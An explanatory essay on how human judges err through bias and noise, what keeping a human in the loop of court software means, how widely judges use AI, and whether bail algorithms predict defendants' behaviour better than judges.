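# Human Judges and Human Error: Keeping People in the Loop of Legal Decisions

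## What does keeping a human in the loop of a legal decision mean?

Judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, how long a convicted person serves, and which parent a child lives with. They have always had help from clerks, probation officers and law books, and for a decade or more many have also used software. Some programs predict how a defendant will behave after release. Newer ones search case law, summarise evidence or write first drafts of rulings. Most people who write rules for such software insist that a person must still decide, an arrangement usually called a "human in the loop". A court's obligations under this arrangement depend on what the software does and what would happen if the person did nothing.

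### Software that administers, advises or decides

Much court software does administrative work, such as transcribing hearings, translating documents, removing names from judgments before publication and sorting incoming cases. *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (Satterthwaite, 2025), a report by the UN's Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, gives Brazil's VICTOR system as a prominent example. VICTOR helps the Supreme Court check whether appeals are admissible, and takes a couple of seconds to do a task that takes a person 44 minutes on average.

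Even administrative tasks can affect how a case is decided. In Poland, a program assigns cases to judges at random, and if judges differ in how they decide, the assignment can affect the outcome. A Warsaw court has asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to rule on the program, because its source code is not public and outsiders can hardly tell whether someone could manipulate it. In one draw, the program gave 56 cases to a single judge and few or none to others.

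Other software, such as risk assessment tools and language models, advises the judge. A risk assessment tool is a statistical formula that scores how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. The best-known example is COMPAS, which some American judges have consulted at sentencing. A language model is an AI system trained on text that can answer questions about a case file or draft a ruling. American federal judges are trying such models for jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026), and one Florida magistrate judge told a conference that he had used an AI tool during a hearing to research a point that had just come up. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* covers an April 2026 lecture in which Eric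 Posner, a law professor, described a federal appellate judge who asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The judge found the answer helpful and disclosed the experiment in writing, though the case was decided on other grounds.

Software that decides cases is rarer. Satterthwaite reports that some states have begun to use automated decisions, or are considering them, for high-volume disputes such as air passengers' complaints, with a judge supervising. The American Arbitration Association, a private dispute-resolution body, has built an AI arbitration platform, and automated judging may first become established in private disputes of that kind.

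The line between advising and deciding is hard to maintain. Satterthwaite gives the example of a summary that plays down some of the evidence. A judge who reads the summary instead of the file may disregard that evidence and will still sign the ruling as her own.

### In the loop and on the loop

A human is in the loop when a person must approve or make each decision before it takes effect. A human is on the loop when a system decides by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) write in *Humanwashing* that designers must decide, among other things, whether the machine acts unless someone stops it or only when a person tells it to.

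An invented bail case shows the difference. A bail decision settles whether an arrested person goes free until trial, and on what conditions. Police arrest a 24-year-old man for breaking into a car. He has one earlier conviction and has missed a court date. Jail staff enter his age, charge and record into a risk assessment tool, which returns a score of 4 on a scale from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release him with a weekly check-in.

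With a human in the loop, the man goes before a judge the next morning. She has the score, the police report and a few minutes. His lawyer explains that he missed the earlier court date because he was in hospital, which the formula has no field for. The judge can follow the recommendation or override it, which means departing from it, either by dropping the check-ins or by keeping him in jail. Until she signs an order, his case does not move forward and he stays in his cell.

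Suppose the arrest and the score are the same, but the human is now on the loop. The county has set the program to release everyone who scores 4 or less and to hold everyone above that. At two in the morning, the program orders the man's release with weekly check-ins. A duty judge sees such orders on a screen and has two hours to stop any of them. She stops none, and the man is released. If he had scored 5 and she had again done nothing, he would have stayed in jail. Nobody hears the story about the hospital unless the duty judge looks for it.

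With a human in the loop, the tool's recommendation has no effect unless the judge acts on it, whereas with a human on the loop, it takes effect unless she intervenes. But a judge with forty files to clear before lunch can sign every recommendation she gets, and then her court has a human in the loop on paper but something close to a human on the loop in practice. One cause is what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should have led one to reject it.

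Wilson and colleagues want people to use the phrase "human in the loop" far less. They quote a typical definition, which requires only human input "at some level", and call it so vague that it is practically meaningless. They call the result humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing, because a developer or an agency can reassure people by mentioning a human in the loop without showing what the human changes. They also object to the metaphor. In an engineer's loop, readings travel from a sensor to a controller and instructions travel back to the machine, so an operator in the loop can see the effects of her commands. A legal decision has no such return path, and a judge who releases a defendant may never hear whether he came to court. This is a fair complaint about the word "loop", and it matters for whether judges can learn from their mistakes. But the narrow definitions are still usable,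 because one can still ask of any court whether a decision takes effect without a person's approval.

### Two kinds of error

Testing whether the person improves the decision requires a way to measure mistakes. Statisticians divide error into bias and noise. Bias is error that leans in one direction on average, such as against one group of defendants. Noise is unwanted variation between decisions on similar cases, whether by different judges or by the same judge at different times.

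Suppose three judges sentence the same offender for the same crime. The right sentence is 5 years, but they give 3, 6 and 9.

| | Sentence | Error (from 5) | Error squared | Distance from the mean (6) | Distance squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 3 | −2 | 4 | −3 | 9 |
| Judge B | 6 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge C | 9 | +4 | 16 | +3 | 9 |
| Average | 6 | +1 | 7 | 0 | 6 |

The judges average 6 years, one year too many, so their bias is 1 and its square is 1. The spread of their sentences around their own average, the variance, is 6. The average of their squared errors is 7, which is the sum of the two:

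mean squared error = bias squared + noise squared (the variance)

This holds for any set of numbers. Each judge's error is the difference between her answer and the group's mean, plus the difference between that mean and the right answer. Squaring that sum gives the two squares and a cross term, which averages to zero because differences from a mean always add up to zero.

Noise makes up six sevenths of the error in this example. Taking a year off every sentence would remove the bias, but the sentences would still be 2, 5 and 8 years, with a mean squared error of 6. Leaving the bias alone and getting all three judges to give 6 years would reduce the error to 1. A machine is attractive because it can give the same answer every time, but it can still be inaccurate. A program that always gave 8 years would have no noise and a mean squared error of 9, which is worse than the judges' 7. The formula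 also involves a value judgment, since it counts a year too few as exactly as bad as a year too many, and many people think undeserved years in prison are worse.

The example assumed we knew that the right sentence was 5. Without that number, we could still calculate the mean of 6 and the variance of 6, since they depend only on what the judges did, but we couldn't calculate the bias. Researchers can therefore measure noise by giving several judges the same file, even when the correct ruling is disputed. They can also check whether judges treat two groups differently when the facts are alike, but they can't measure overall accuracy without knowing the correct rulings.

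Bail decisions can be only partly checked against outcomes, because we can see whether a released defendant comes to court but not what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A new arrest records what the police did, which may not match what the defendant did. Sentencing decisions can't be checked this way at all, since no later event shows that five years was the right sentence. A higher court may reverse a judge on a question of law, but its ruling is also a human opinion.

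Sometimes people even disagree about what counts as a mistake, and more data would not settle the disagreement. Posner and his collaborators compared human judges with language models on a war crimes case, in versions with a sympathetic and an unsympathetic defendant. The defendant's character slightly influenced the judges. It did not affect the models, which applied the rule. Posner calls this formalism, which means deciding by the legal rule alone, without regard to sympathy or fairness in the particular case. A formalist would fault the judges for being influenced, while a legal realist, who thinks that judging properly draws on experience and a sense of fairness, might fault the models' decisions.

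### How far judges use AI now

The best figures on American judges' use of AI come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026). The researchers drew a random sample of 502 judges from a population of 1,738 federal judges, matching the population's proportions of four types of judge. They emailed the sample a questionnaire in December 2025, and 112 judges (22.3%) answered. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and 38.4% never had. The most common use was legal research (30.0%), followed by reviewing documents (15.5%).

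Very few judges reported using AI for anything closer to the decision itself. Of the 110 who answered the question about tasks, five (4.5%) said they used AI to inform decisions and two (1.8%) said they used it to make them. The option on the form read only "make decisions", so it is unclear what those two meant.

These numbers are uncertain. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, or more likely to keep quiet about it, and only six appeals judges took part. Fifteen respondents reported using one of the listed tools, then said a few questions later that they did not use AI in their work. Judges also don't always know what their staff do. They put the use of AI for legal research by others in their chambers at 39.8%, but some wrote that they did not know what their staff did. About a quarter had no official policy on AI in chambers, and a fifth formally banned it. One judge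 described a law clerk who, out of curiosity, had a model write a memo that she had already written herself. Ten of the 11 cases in the model's version were fake.

For the rest of the world, an often-cited figure is that 44% of "judicial operators" use AI at work. It comes from a late 2023 UNESCO survey and is weaker than it looks. Gutiérrez and Peralta (2025), in *Use of AI tools in the Colombian Judiciary*, explain that UNESCO recruited the 563 respondents, from 96 countries, through its own network, and that they included prosecutors, lawyers and legal researchers. Half of the users had used AI only monthly or once. It may be more telling that only 9% of respondents said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training (UNESCO, 2024).

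Gutiérrez and Peralta also surveyed Colombian judicial staff in 2024, at the start and end of a voluntary 50-hour course on AI. About a third of the 1,391 who answered at the start used AI for work, as did nearly half of the 824 who answered at the end. More than 80% of the users relied on free versions. The two researchers worry that these services may pass confidential material to third parties.

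Official policy has since widened access in some places. Judges across the courts and tribunals service of England and Wales now have Microsoft's Copilot assistant on their own platform. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) warns that deployment is outpacing independent evidence of its effects. Vos (2026) expects AI to be used in every aspect of lawyers' and judges' work, as he said in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, a speech he gave as head of civil justice in England and Wales.

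### Two views of the person in the loop

Those who want people to decide base their argument on the nature of judging. Human rights law gives everyone the right to an independent and impartial tribunal, which Satterthwaite reads as a right to a human judge. The judges she consulted agreed that AI must never replace a person in final decisions. Some pointed to family courts, where rulings call for nuance and human understanding. Others said that a criminal defendant keeps his dignity only if a human being determines his guilt, or that a machine cannot reason and so cannot give a reasoned decision. Pakistan's Supreme Court, in a 2025 ruling on judges' use of AI, said the legitimacy of justice rests on the belief that "a fellow human has truly listened, understood and acted with conscience". Posner adds that a model can write plausible reasons for a ruling, but it is not clear that those reasons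 produced it. On this view, the hospital story in the bail case is not unusual, because there will always be facts that a rule's drafters did not foresee, and someone has to notice them and answer for the result.

The opposing view is that the person is the unreliable part of the process. Posner and his collaborators also gave judges and models a problem about which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. If this holds more widely, requiring a person to approve every decision would make decisions less consistent, and each override could turn a right answer into a wrong one. Human judges are also scarce. Brazil has more than 80 million cases awaiting judgment, and about a third of the world's prisoners are awaiting trial. People who hold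 this view can accept that machines are biased. They argue only that machines make less error overall, and that having a human judge does little to console someone who is jailed by mistake.

In Posner's own experiments, the models did better on consistency, but he still wants people to judge. He notes that law students apply rules as rigidly as the models do, yet nobody proposes making them judges. For close cases, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." Neither answer in such a case is an error, so a more accurate judge would not help, and he is asking instead for a person to argue with.

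## How biased and inconsistent are human judges?

Judges disagree even about fairly ordinary cases, sometimes by years of prison. Their inconsistency would matter little if it were limited to the cases for which Posner wants a human, which are so close that neither answer is an error. Researchers know more about this inconsistency than about judges' biases because they can measure it without knowing the right answer. They can give several judges the same file, or compare judges who are assigned cases at random. The studies of bias vary more in quality, and two of the most quoted, on judges' meals and on the weather, are among the weakest.

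### One file, many sentences

In 1974 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, published an experiment in which 50 judges in and around New York read identical reports on a series of offenders and said what sentence they would impose. In one case the harshest judge chose 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine, while the most lenient chose 3 years. According to *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999), the disagreement came from the whole group, not just a few eccentrics. More experienced judges were no more likely to agree with their colleagues.

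A larger study followed in 1979, when interviewers visited 264 federal district judges and asked each to sentence 16 invented offenders, eight bank robbers and eight fraudsters. Each file contained seven facts, such as the offender's age, his record and the money involved. Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, analysed the answers of 208 of these judges, who gave an average prison term of 84 months. The researchers then worked out how much of the variation in sentences came from the facts of the case and how much from the judge.

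| Decision | Facts of the case | Judge's general severity | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to imprison | 37% | 10% | 53% |
| Length of prison term | 45% | 21% | 34% |
| Length of supervision | 1% | 55% | 44% |
| Size of fine | 4% | 38% | 58% |

The last column includes what statisticians call interactions between judge and case. Suppose one judge is hard on robbers and mild on fraudsters, and another is the reverse. Their average sentences may be identical, yet they will disagree about nearly every offender. For prison terms, interactions between the judge and a single fact made up 22.8 of the 34 points. With the 21 points for general severity added, disagreement between judges produced about 44% of the variation in prison terms, almost exactly as much as the facts did.

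Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) use this study as a main example in *Noise*, where they argue that organisations of all kinds contain far more unwanted variation than their managers suspect. They estimate that two random judges would differ by 3.8 years, on average, over an offender whose average sentence was 7 years. They call differences in general severity "level noise" and differences in how judges weigh particular facts "pattern noise". They add "occasion noise", the variation in one judge's decisions from day to day, which the 1979 interviews could not measure because each judge saw each file only once. They also argue that noise does not even out, because an offender who serves three years too many gets no benefit when another serves three too few.

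These numbers may not fully carry over to real courtrooms. The judges had seven facts on a card, with no defendant in front of them and no lawyers arguing, and more information might have brought them closer together. Clancy and colleagues doubt that it would have helped much, since earlier research found that people who set sentences or grant parole rarely use more than about five factors. But they present their figures as signs of disagreement among judges, not as precise measures of it. The files also used extreme values, such as no record or a dozen arrests, which probably made the facts of the case look more influential than they would among real offenders, who are more alike.

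### Asylum and the draw of a judge

Judges differ widely in asylum cases, even though a real person's safety is at stake. Many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so over time each judge should receive a similar mix of strong and weak claims. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) used this to compare American immigration judges' decisions from 2000 to 2004. Among the 23 Miami judges who had each heard at least 50 Colombian applicants, the strictest granted asylum to 5% and the most generous to 88%. Among Los Angeles judges who heard Chinese applicants, the range was 9% to 81%. The paper concludes that the most important moment in a case is often when a clerk assigns it to a judge.

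Auerbach and Sobel (2026), in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, think this picture is badly exaggerated. They mainly object that grant rates show how often a judge grants asylum but not to whom. Two judges who each grant half their cases might agree on every case or on none. Some judges may also get more of a certain type of case, such as those involving children, and judges who served in different years could not have been assigned the same cases. Comparing the two most extreme judges in a court also reveals little about how much a typical pair differs.

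The first of these points means only that a gap in grant rates can understate disagreement. If two judges would grant 88% and 5% of the same set of cases, they must disagree on at least 83% of them. The objections about unlike caseloads and atypical pairs are stronger, and Auerbach and Sobel designed their analysis around them. They took applications filed between 2007 and 2014 in the 16 busiest courts and compared the judge who first received each case with a colleague sitting on the same day. That left 92,218 cases. They estimated how likely each of the two judges was to grant asylum, given the applicant's nationality, language and other recorded facts.

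The colleague never actually decided the case, so the two statisticians could only estimate a range for how often the two judges would have agreed, from 63% to 88% of the time. Their preferred estimate, 78%, assumes that the unrecorded evidence in a case influences both judges in the same direction, about as strongly as the recorded facts do. They compare this to a bench of eight judges on which seven would reach the same decision, and they conclude that the blanket criticism of immigration judges is largely unsubstantiated.

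The numbers support a less generous conclusion. At 78% agreement, more than one applicant in five would have got a different result from another judge in the same court, and even the most favourable limit leaves more than one in ten. Some of the agreement also tells us little about consistency. In Atlanta judges granted under 2% of applications, and judges who refuse nearly everyone will nearly always agree. Across the data, only about 40% of cases ended in a grant or a denial. The rest were withdrawn, abandoned or otherwise closed, and Auerbach and Sobel count them all as "not granted". This is reasonable, since an applicant may withdraw because of the judge she drew, but it means that two judges can "agree" about a case that neither would have decided. In New York, where judges granted more than half of applications, agreement was lower, and six of the 20 busiest judges differed markedly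 from their colleagues. The reanalysis does show that the range from 5% to 88% is a poor guide to the ordinary case.

Asylum appeals in Switzerland provide a cleaner test. A program at the Federal Administrative Court assigns each appeal to three judges, mainly by language and workload, and picks one of them to chair. In autumn 2007, the same three judges ruled on two similar appeals by men from Guinea within six weeks. They rejected the first and sent the second back for reconsideration. The most obvious difference between the cases was which judge chaired.

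Hangartner, Lauderdale and Spirig (2025), in *Inferring Individual Preferences from Group Decisions*, studied 1,739 appeals from that year. The court does not publish individual votes, so they inferred each judge's leanings from the decisions of the many panels that judge sat on. Deciding alone, the strictest judge would have granted 4.6% of comparable appeals and the most lenient 34.7%. They estimate that at least 8.4% of cases would have come out differently before another panel. That figure assumes that judges agree on which appeals are stronger and differ only on how strong an appeal must be to succeed. If their views of the merits were unrelated, the figure would be 26.9%. The researchers believe the true figure is closer to the lower one, because judges surely share some sense of which claims are strong.

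Having three judges hear each case made the outcome slightly less dependent on which judges were assigned. In about 45% of cases, the chair, who writes the first draft, seems to have decided the outcome regardless of the other two. If chairs had always done so, the share of cases whose outcome depended on the assignment would have risen from 8.4% to 10.3%. Panels therefore bring a modest improvement for the work of two extra judges, though it would presumably be larger if those judges deferred less to the chair.

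Judges are also inconsistent with themselves. *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) found that American asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to refuse an applicant if they had granted the previous one. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a run of one result makes the other more likely, as when a roulette player bets on black after several reds. The effect was stronger after longer runs and among less experienced judges. It is much smaller than the differences between judges, but the previous applicant's case is legally irrelevant to the next.

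### Dice, damages and hindsight

To detect bias, researchers vary one detail that should make no difference and check whether decisions change. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) did this with 167 federal magistrate judges in *Inside the Judicial Mind*. The judges read about a man severely injured by a truck and said how much they would award him. Half of them first had to rule on a plainly hopeless request to dismiss the case for being worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. Those judges awarded $882,000 on average, while the others awarded $1,249,000. Psychologists call this anchoring, because the first number a person considers pulls later estimates toward it.

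The same judges also showed framing effects. About 40% favoured a settlement when the question described the plaintiff's possible gains, but only 25% did when it described the defendant's possible losses, although the stakes were equivalent. The judges also showed hindsight bias. Those who had learned how an appeal ended were more likely to say they would have predicted that outcome. The judges resisted framing somewhat better than other groups had, which is some evidence that training or experience helps.

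In a better-known German experiment, reported in *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) asked legal professionals to sentence a shoplifter. Each participant set the prosecutor's demand by throwing a pair of dice, which the researchers had loaded to total either 3 or 9. Although everyone had seen the number come from the dice, sentences averaged 5.3 months among those who threw a 3 and 7.8 months among those who threw a 9. The sample was small and not everyone in it was a judge, so the exact gap deserves little weight. The general finding is much better supported. Bystranowski and colleagues (2021) pooled about thirty studies in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* and found a clear average anchoring effect.

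A prosecutor's demand is a more damaging anchor than a hopeless motion or a roll of dice. Those seldom play a part in real sentencing, but the demand always does, and the prosecutor chooses it. Anchoring biases sentences against defendants if all prosecutors ask for too much, and it adds noise if some ask for much more than others.

Judges may also use far less of a case file than they claim. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on how judges combine information. In one experiment on bail, a rule using only two factors best described how 75.5% of the participants decided, and a later study of two British courts found the same pattern. American courts that say they weigh up to thirteen factors in trademark disputes appear to rely on two. Using few factors is not necessarily a mistake, since simple rules can be surprisingly accurate. But it weakens the claim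 that human judges take in everything about a case that a formula leaves out.

These experiments show that judges make mistakes, but none of them tested a machine on the same task. Some advocates of automation still conclude from them that machines should decide. On this evidence, Lopes (2025) is fair to object, in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, that AI systems have errors and biases of their own, which may be harder to detect and can affect many more cases.

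### Race and gender

Black defendants in the United States receive harsher sentences on average, but average sentences can't show how much of the difference comes from judges. Police, prosecutors and legislators all act before the judge does, and cases differ in ways that no database records. In *Do Judges Vary in Their Treatment of Race?*, Abrams, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2012) avoided part of this problem by studying felony cases that were randomly assigned to judges in Cook County, which includes Chicago. If judges ignored race, the gap between black and white defendants should be about the same in every judge's caseload, apart from chance. The gap in imprisonment rates varied between judges by more than chance would explain, so at least some judges let race affect who went to prison. The gap in sentence length did not vary detectably. This method can't show how the average judge treats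 race, because it would find nothing if all judges discriminated equally.

Studies disagree on whether judges favour their own group. In *Judicial Ingroup Bias in the Shadow of Terrorism*, Shayo and Zussman (2011) found that a claim in Israeli small claims courts was 17 to 20% more likely to succeed before a judge of the claimant's own ethnicity, Arab or Jewish, and that the bias was greater where there had been more terrorism nearby. In *In-Group Bias in the Indian Judiciary*, Ash and colleagues (2025) examined more than five million Indian criminal cases and found effects close to zero for shared gender and shared religion. Such bias evidently depends on place and time, so a percentage from one country's courts can't be assumed to hold in another's.

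Experimental results are similarly mixed. Rachlinski and colleagues (2009) tested 133 American judges in *Does Unconscious Racial Bias Affect Trial Judges?* Most of the white judges associated white faces with good words more readily than they did black faces. But when a case file explicitly stated the defendant's race, the judges treated black and white defendants about the same. The researchers suspected that judges who notice race in a file try to correct for it. Judges who know they are in a study may try harder than they would on a busy day in court.

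The gap between men and women is larger and gets less attention. Starr (2015), in *Estimating Gender Disparities in Federal Criminal Cases*, found that men received sentences 63% longer than women who had been arrested for similar offences and had similar records. Gender can't be randomly assigned, so part of the gap may reflect things she could not observe, such as a minor role in the crime or sole care of children. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several experiments and court studies that found a gap in the same direction, and group them under "benevolent sexism".

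### Hungry judges and hot days

Probably the most famous study of judges is *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges who sat on parole boards. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session, but the rate fell almost to zero by the end and returned to about 65% after the break. The paper suggests that repeated decisions tire judges, who then choose the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he is.

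The fatigue explanation works only if the order of cases is unrelated to their merits. *Overlooked Factors in the Analysis of Parole Decisions* (Weinshall-Margel and Shapard, 2011) reported that the order was not random, based on what people who worked with the boards said. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Those prisoners won only about 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners who had a lawyer. A run of weak cases before each break would produce the same pattern as fatigue. The original researchers replied that the pattern persisted after they accounted for legal representation.

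*The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) showed that scheduling could also explain some of the drop in approvals before breaks. The judges took about seven minutes to grant a request and about five to refuse one. If judges avoid starting cases they expect to be long just before a break, the last cases of a session will tend to be quick refusals. When Glöckner simulated judges who planned their time this way but never tired, approvals still dropped markedly before each break. He concluded that the original study had overestimated the effect, but he did not rule out that some of it was real. The size of the effect should have raised suspicion anyway, because if hunger could cut a judge's approval rate from 65% to almost nothing several times a day, lawyers would have noticed long ago and competed for morning slots.

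The evidence that temperature affects judges is weaker. In *Temperature and Decisions*, Heyes and Saberian (2019) studied 207,000 American immigration cases and reported that a 10°F rise in outdoor temperature reduced decisions in the applicant's favour by 6.55%, even though the judges worked indoors. In a comment in the same journal, Spamann (2022) corrected errors in the data, added many more years of cases, and found an effect close to zero.

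These failures have a common cause. A researcher who looks for links between rulings and the many things that vary from day to day will find some by chance, and the strange ones make the news. A finding deserves more trust when several teams have reached it by different methods. The large differences between judges and the effect of anchoring meet that standard, as does racial bias among some judges in some courts. The temperature effect does not, and the parole study doesn't establish how hunger affects judges.

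### Strict judges and mistaken judges

So far, differences between judges have counted as noise, which is unwanted by definition. A strict judge might object that she has made no mistake and simply cares more about the victims of crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take this objection seriously. Any judge deciding bail will sometimes jail a person who would have behaved well and sometimes release one who won't. Unless her predictions improve, she can make fewer mistakes of one kind only by making more of the other.

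A little arithmetic shows how far apart two careful judges can end up. Let p be the chance that a defendant will commit a crime if released, R the harm of releasing someone who does, and D the harm of jailing someone who would not have. Jailing him makes sense when the expected harm of release, p × R, is greater than the expected harm of jail, (1 − p) × D. Rearranged, the condition is:

p > D / (D + R)

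A judge who thinks jailing someone needlessly is twice as bad as releasing someone who commits a crime will jail only defendants whose risk of committing one is above two thirds. A judge who thinks the crime is twice as bad will jail everyone whose risk is above one third. If a defendant's risk is one half, the first judge will release him and the second will jail him, even though they read his file the same way and neither reasoned badly.

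Much of the disagreement in the 1979 interviews seems to have been of this kind. Clancy and colleagues asked judges what they hoped to achieve with particular sentences. A majority named the same goal in only three of the 16 cases, and each time it was to deter other people from crime. Judges who wanted to keep an offender off the streets tended to give the longest terms, and judges who wanted to reform him tended to give the shortest. Judges who called themselves liberal gave less prison time than conservatives did. In the Swiss court, judges from the left-wing Social Democrats would have granted 20.3% of comparable appeals, and judges from the right-wing People's Party 4.8%. The parties' judges ranked in the same order as their members of parliament did in votes on asylum.

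Principle can't excuse the influence of dice or the gambler's fallacy. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite evidence that ideology distorts how judges read evidence and precedents, so a judge may believe she is weighing two harms when she has misjudged the risk. Even when judges differ on principle and each can defend her own threshold, it is indefensible for the threshold a defendant faces to depend on which judge a clerk happens to draw. If the law leaves the balance between the two harms open, the natural remedy is for a legislature or a higher court to settle it, which is roughly what the United States tried with its sentencing guidelines.

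### What sentencing guidelines changed

Before 1987, an American federal judge could choose almost any sentence up to the legal maximum, and higher courts hardly ever reviewed it. Liberals disliked this because similar offenders got different sentences, and conservatives disliked it because they thought many judges were too lenient. Congress responded with the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which set up a commission to write binding guidelines. The commission produced a grid of 258 boxes, each containing a range of sentences. A judge assessed the seriousness of the offence and the offender's criminal record, then chose a sentence from the range in the box where the two met. The top of each range was only 25% above the bottom, and judges could leave the range only in limited circumstances.

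Anderson and colleagues measured the result by comparing judges in the same courthouse, where many districts assigned cases at random. The average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17% (4.9 months) in 1986 and 1987, and by about 11% (3.9 months) from 1988 to 1993. The gap shrank by about a third in percentage terms but only a fifth in months, because average sentences had grown longer. These gaps are much smaller than the 3.8 years in *Noise* because they are differences between judges' averages over whole caseloads. A judge who is harsh on robbers and mild on fraudsters may therefore have an ordinary average.

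The guidelines mostly moved discretion elsewhere in the system. If the charge largely fixes the sentence, the prosecutor who chooses the charge has much of the power that the judge has lost. One prosecutor might choose a charge that carries at least ten years, and another might charge the same defendant with one that carries five. Anderson and colleagues did not try to measure this shift, or how much parole boards had evened out sentences before the reform. They also warn of unwarranted uniformity, in which a rule gives the same sentence to offenders who differ in ways that matter.

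In 2005 the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory. Yang (2014), in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, found that the differences between judges then doubled. TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University that collects government records, reported in 2021 that judges' median prison sentences differed by 16 months or more in half of federal courthouses. The medians were identical in seven courthouses out of 159. These are raw differences, and TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* cautions that not every difference between judges is unwarranted. Still, binding rules seem to have made federal judges more consistent, and making them advisory seems to have undone at least part of the gain.

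A government can also make judges agree more by removing those at one end of the range. American immigration judges work for the Department of Justice, which can dismiss them. Documented's *Trump Admin Fired NYC Immigration Judges With the Highest Asylum Grant Rates* reports that the grant rates of 63 New York judges spanned 92.6 percentage points, without adjusting for differences in their cases. Nationally, the share of applicants who received asylum fell from 38.2% in August 2024 to 19.2% a year later, according to TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), though the decline had begun under the previous administration. Dismissing the most generous judges reduces noise because those who remain are more alike, but it also moves the average towards refusal. If the old average was about right, the court has become more consistent but also biased, and nearly every judge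 would refuse the applicants it now wrongly refuses.

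## Do algorithms predict defendants' behaviour better than judges?

A bail decision depends partly on a prediction, which a court can check at least for the defendants it releases. This makes bail the best place to test whether a formula is more accurate than a judge, not just more consistent. The answer so far depends on the formula. A powerful statistical model that researchers built from New York City records would probably have done better than the city's judges. A much simpler score that American courts use did worse than the judge in a Wisconsin county.

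### What would the jailed defendants have done?

Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 of the 70 miss court. The other 30 stay in jail, so they have no chance to miss court. We can't tell from her record whether 25 of them would have come to court, which would mean she jailed 25 people for nothing, or only 5, which would mean she chose very well. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because outcomes (the "labels") exist only for the people the judge selected for release. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that the problem arises because the data come from the same decision system that researchers are trying to improve.

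Jailed defendants may be riskier than released defendants with the same age, charge and record, because judges also act on information that no database contains. A judge may jail a defendant because he has a gang tattoo, or because he told her that he was leaving the state. If researchers assume that he would have behaved like released defendants with similar files, they will underestimate his risk, and a formula that releases people like him will look safer than it would be in practice.

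Judges may also have aims other than prediction. A judge might expect a single mother to miss court but release her anyway, because she would lose her children if she were jailed. A researcher who scored that decision as a forecast would count it as a mistake, even though the judge forecast correctly. Economists call such aims omitted payoffs. They are a bigger obstacle to comparing judges with algorithms at sentencing, where judges also consider what punishment an offender deserves and what might deter others.

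Laboratory experiments avoid both difficulties by giving people and a formula the same facts and asking only for a prediction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find the results mixed, with people sometimes matching the formula and sometimes doing worse. COMPAS, for example, uses more than 130 variables, yet *Psychological AI*, a paper on building algorithms from psychological research, points out that it predicts no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. Those workers probably did well because of the experiment's design. They learned after each prediction whether they had been right. Judges rarely get such feedback, and people did considerably worse in experiments without it. The workers also saw a short list of relevant facts, whereas a judge has to find them among police reports, victims' statements and lawyers' arguments.

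### Using lenient judges to test strict ones

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) studied bail decisions in New York City. The law limited bail judges to questions of risk, above all whether the defendant would return to court, which made omitted payoffs less of a problem. To deal with selective labels, the researchers used the fact that judges received cases more or less at random and some released many more defendants than others.

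The researchers first trained a model on defendants whom judges had released, since outcomes were known only for those defendants. The model consisted of many small decision trees, built one after another so that each corrected the errors of the trees before it. It estimated a defendant's risk from recorded details such as charges and criminal history.

They then compared lenient judges with strict ones. Because of the random assignment, both should have seen the same mix of defendants. The researchers took the people whom lenient judges had released, ranked them by the model's estimate, and "jailed" the riskiest on paper until the share in jail matched that of the strict judges. Some invented numbers show how this works:

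| | Defendants | Jailed | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judges | 100 | 10 | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judges | 100 | 20 | 80 | 15 |
| Lenient judges, plus the model's ten riskiest jailed | 100 | 20 | 80 | 12 |

The strict judges jailed ten more people than the lenient judges and prevented three missed court dates. Jailing the ten people the model picked instead would have prevented six. That figure doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved, because the lenient judges had released all ten of the model's picks and court records show what they did. But the comparison keeps in jail the ten people the lenient judges jailed, so it tests a model that adds to judges' decisions, not one that replaces them.

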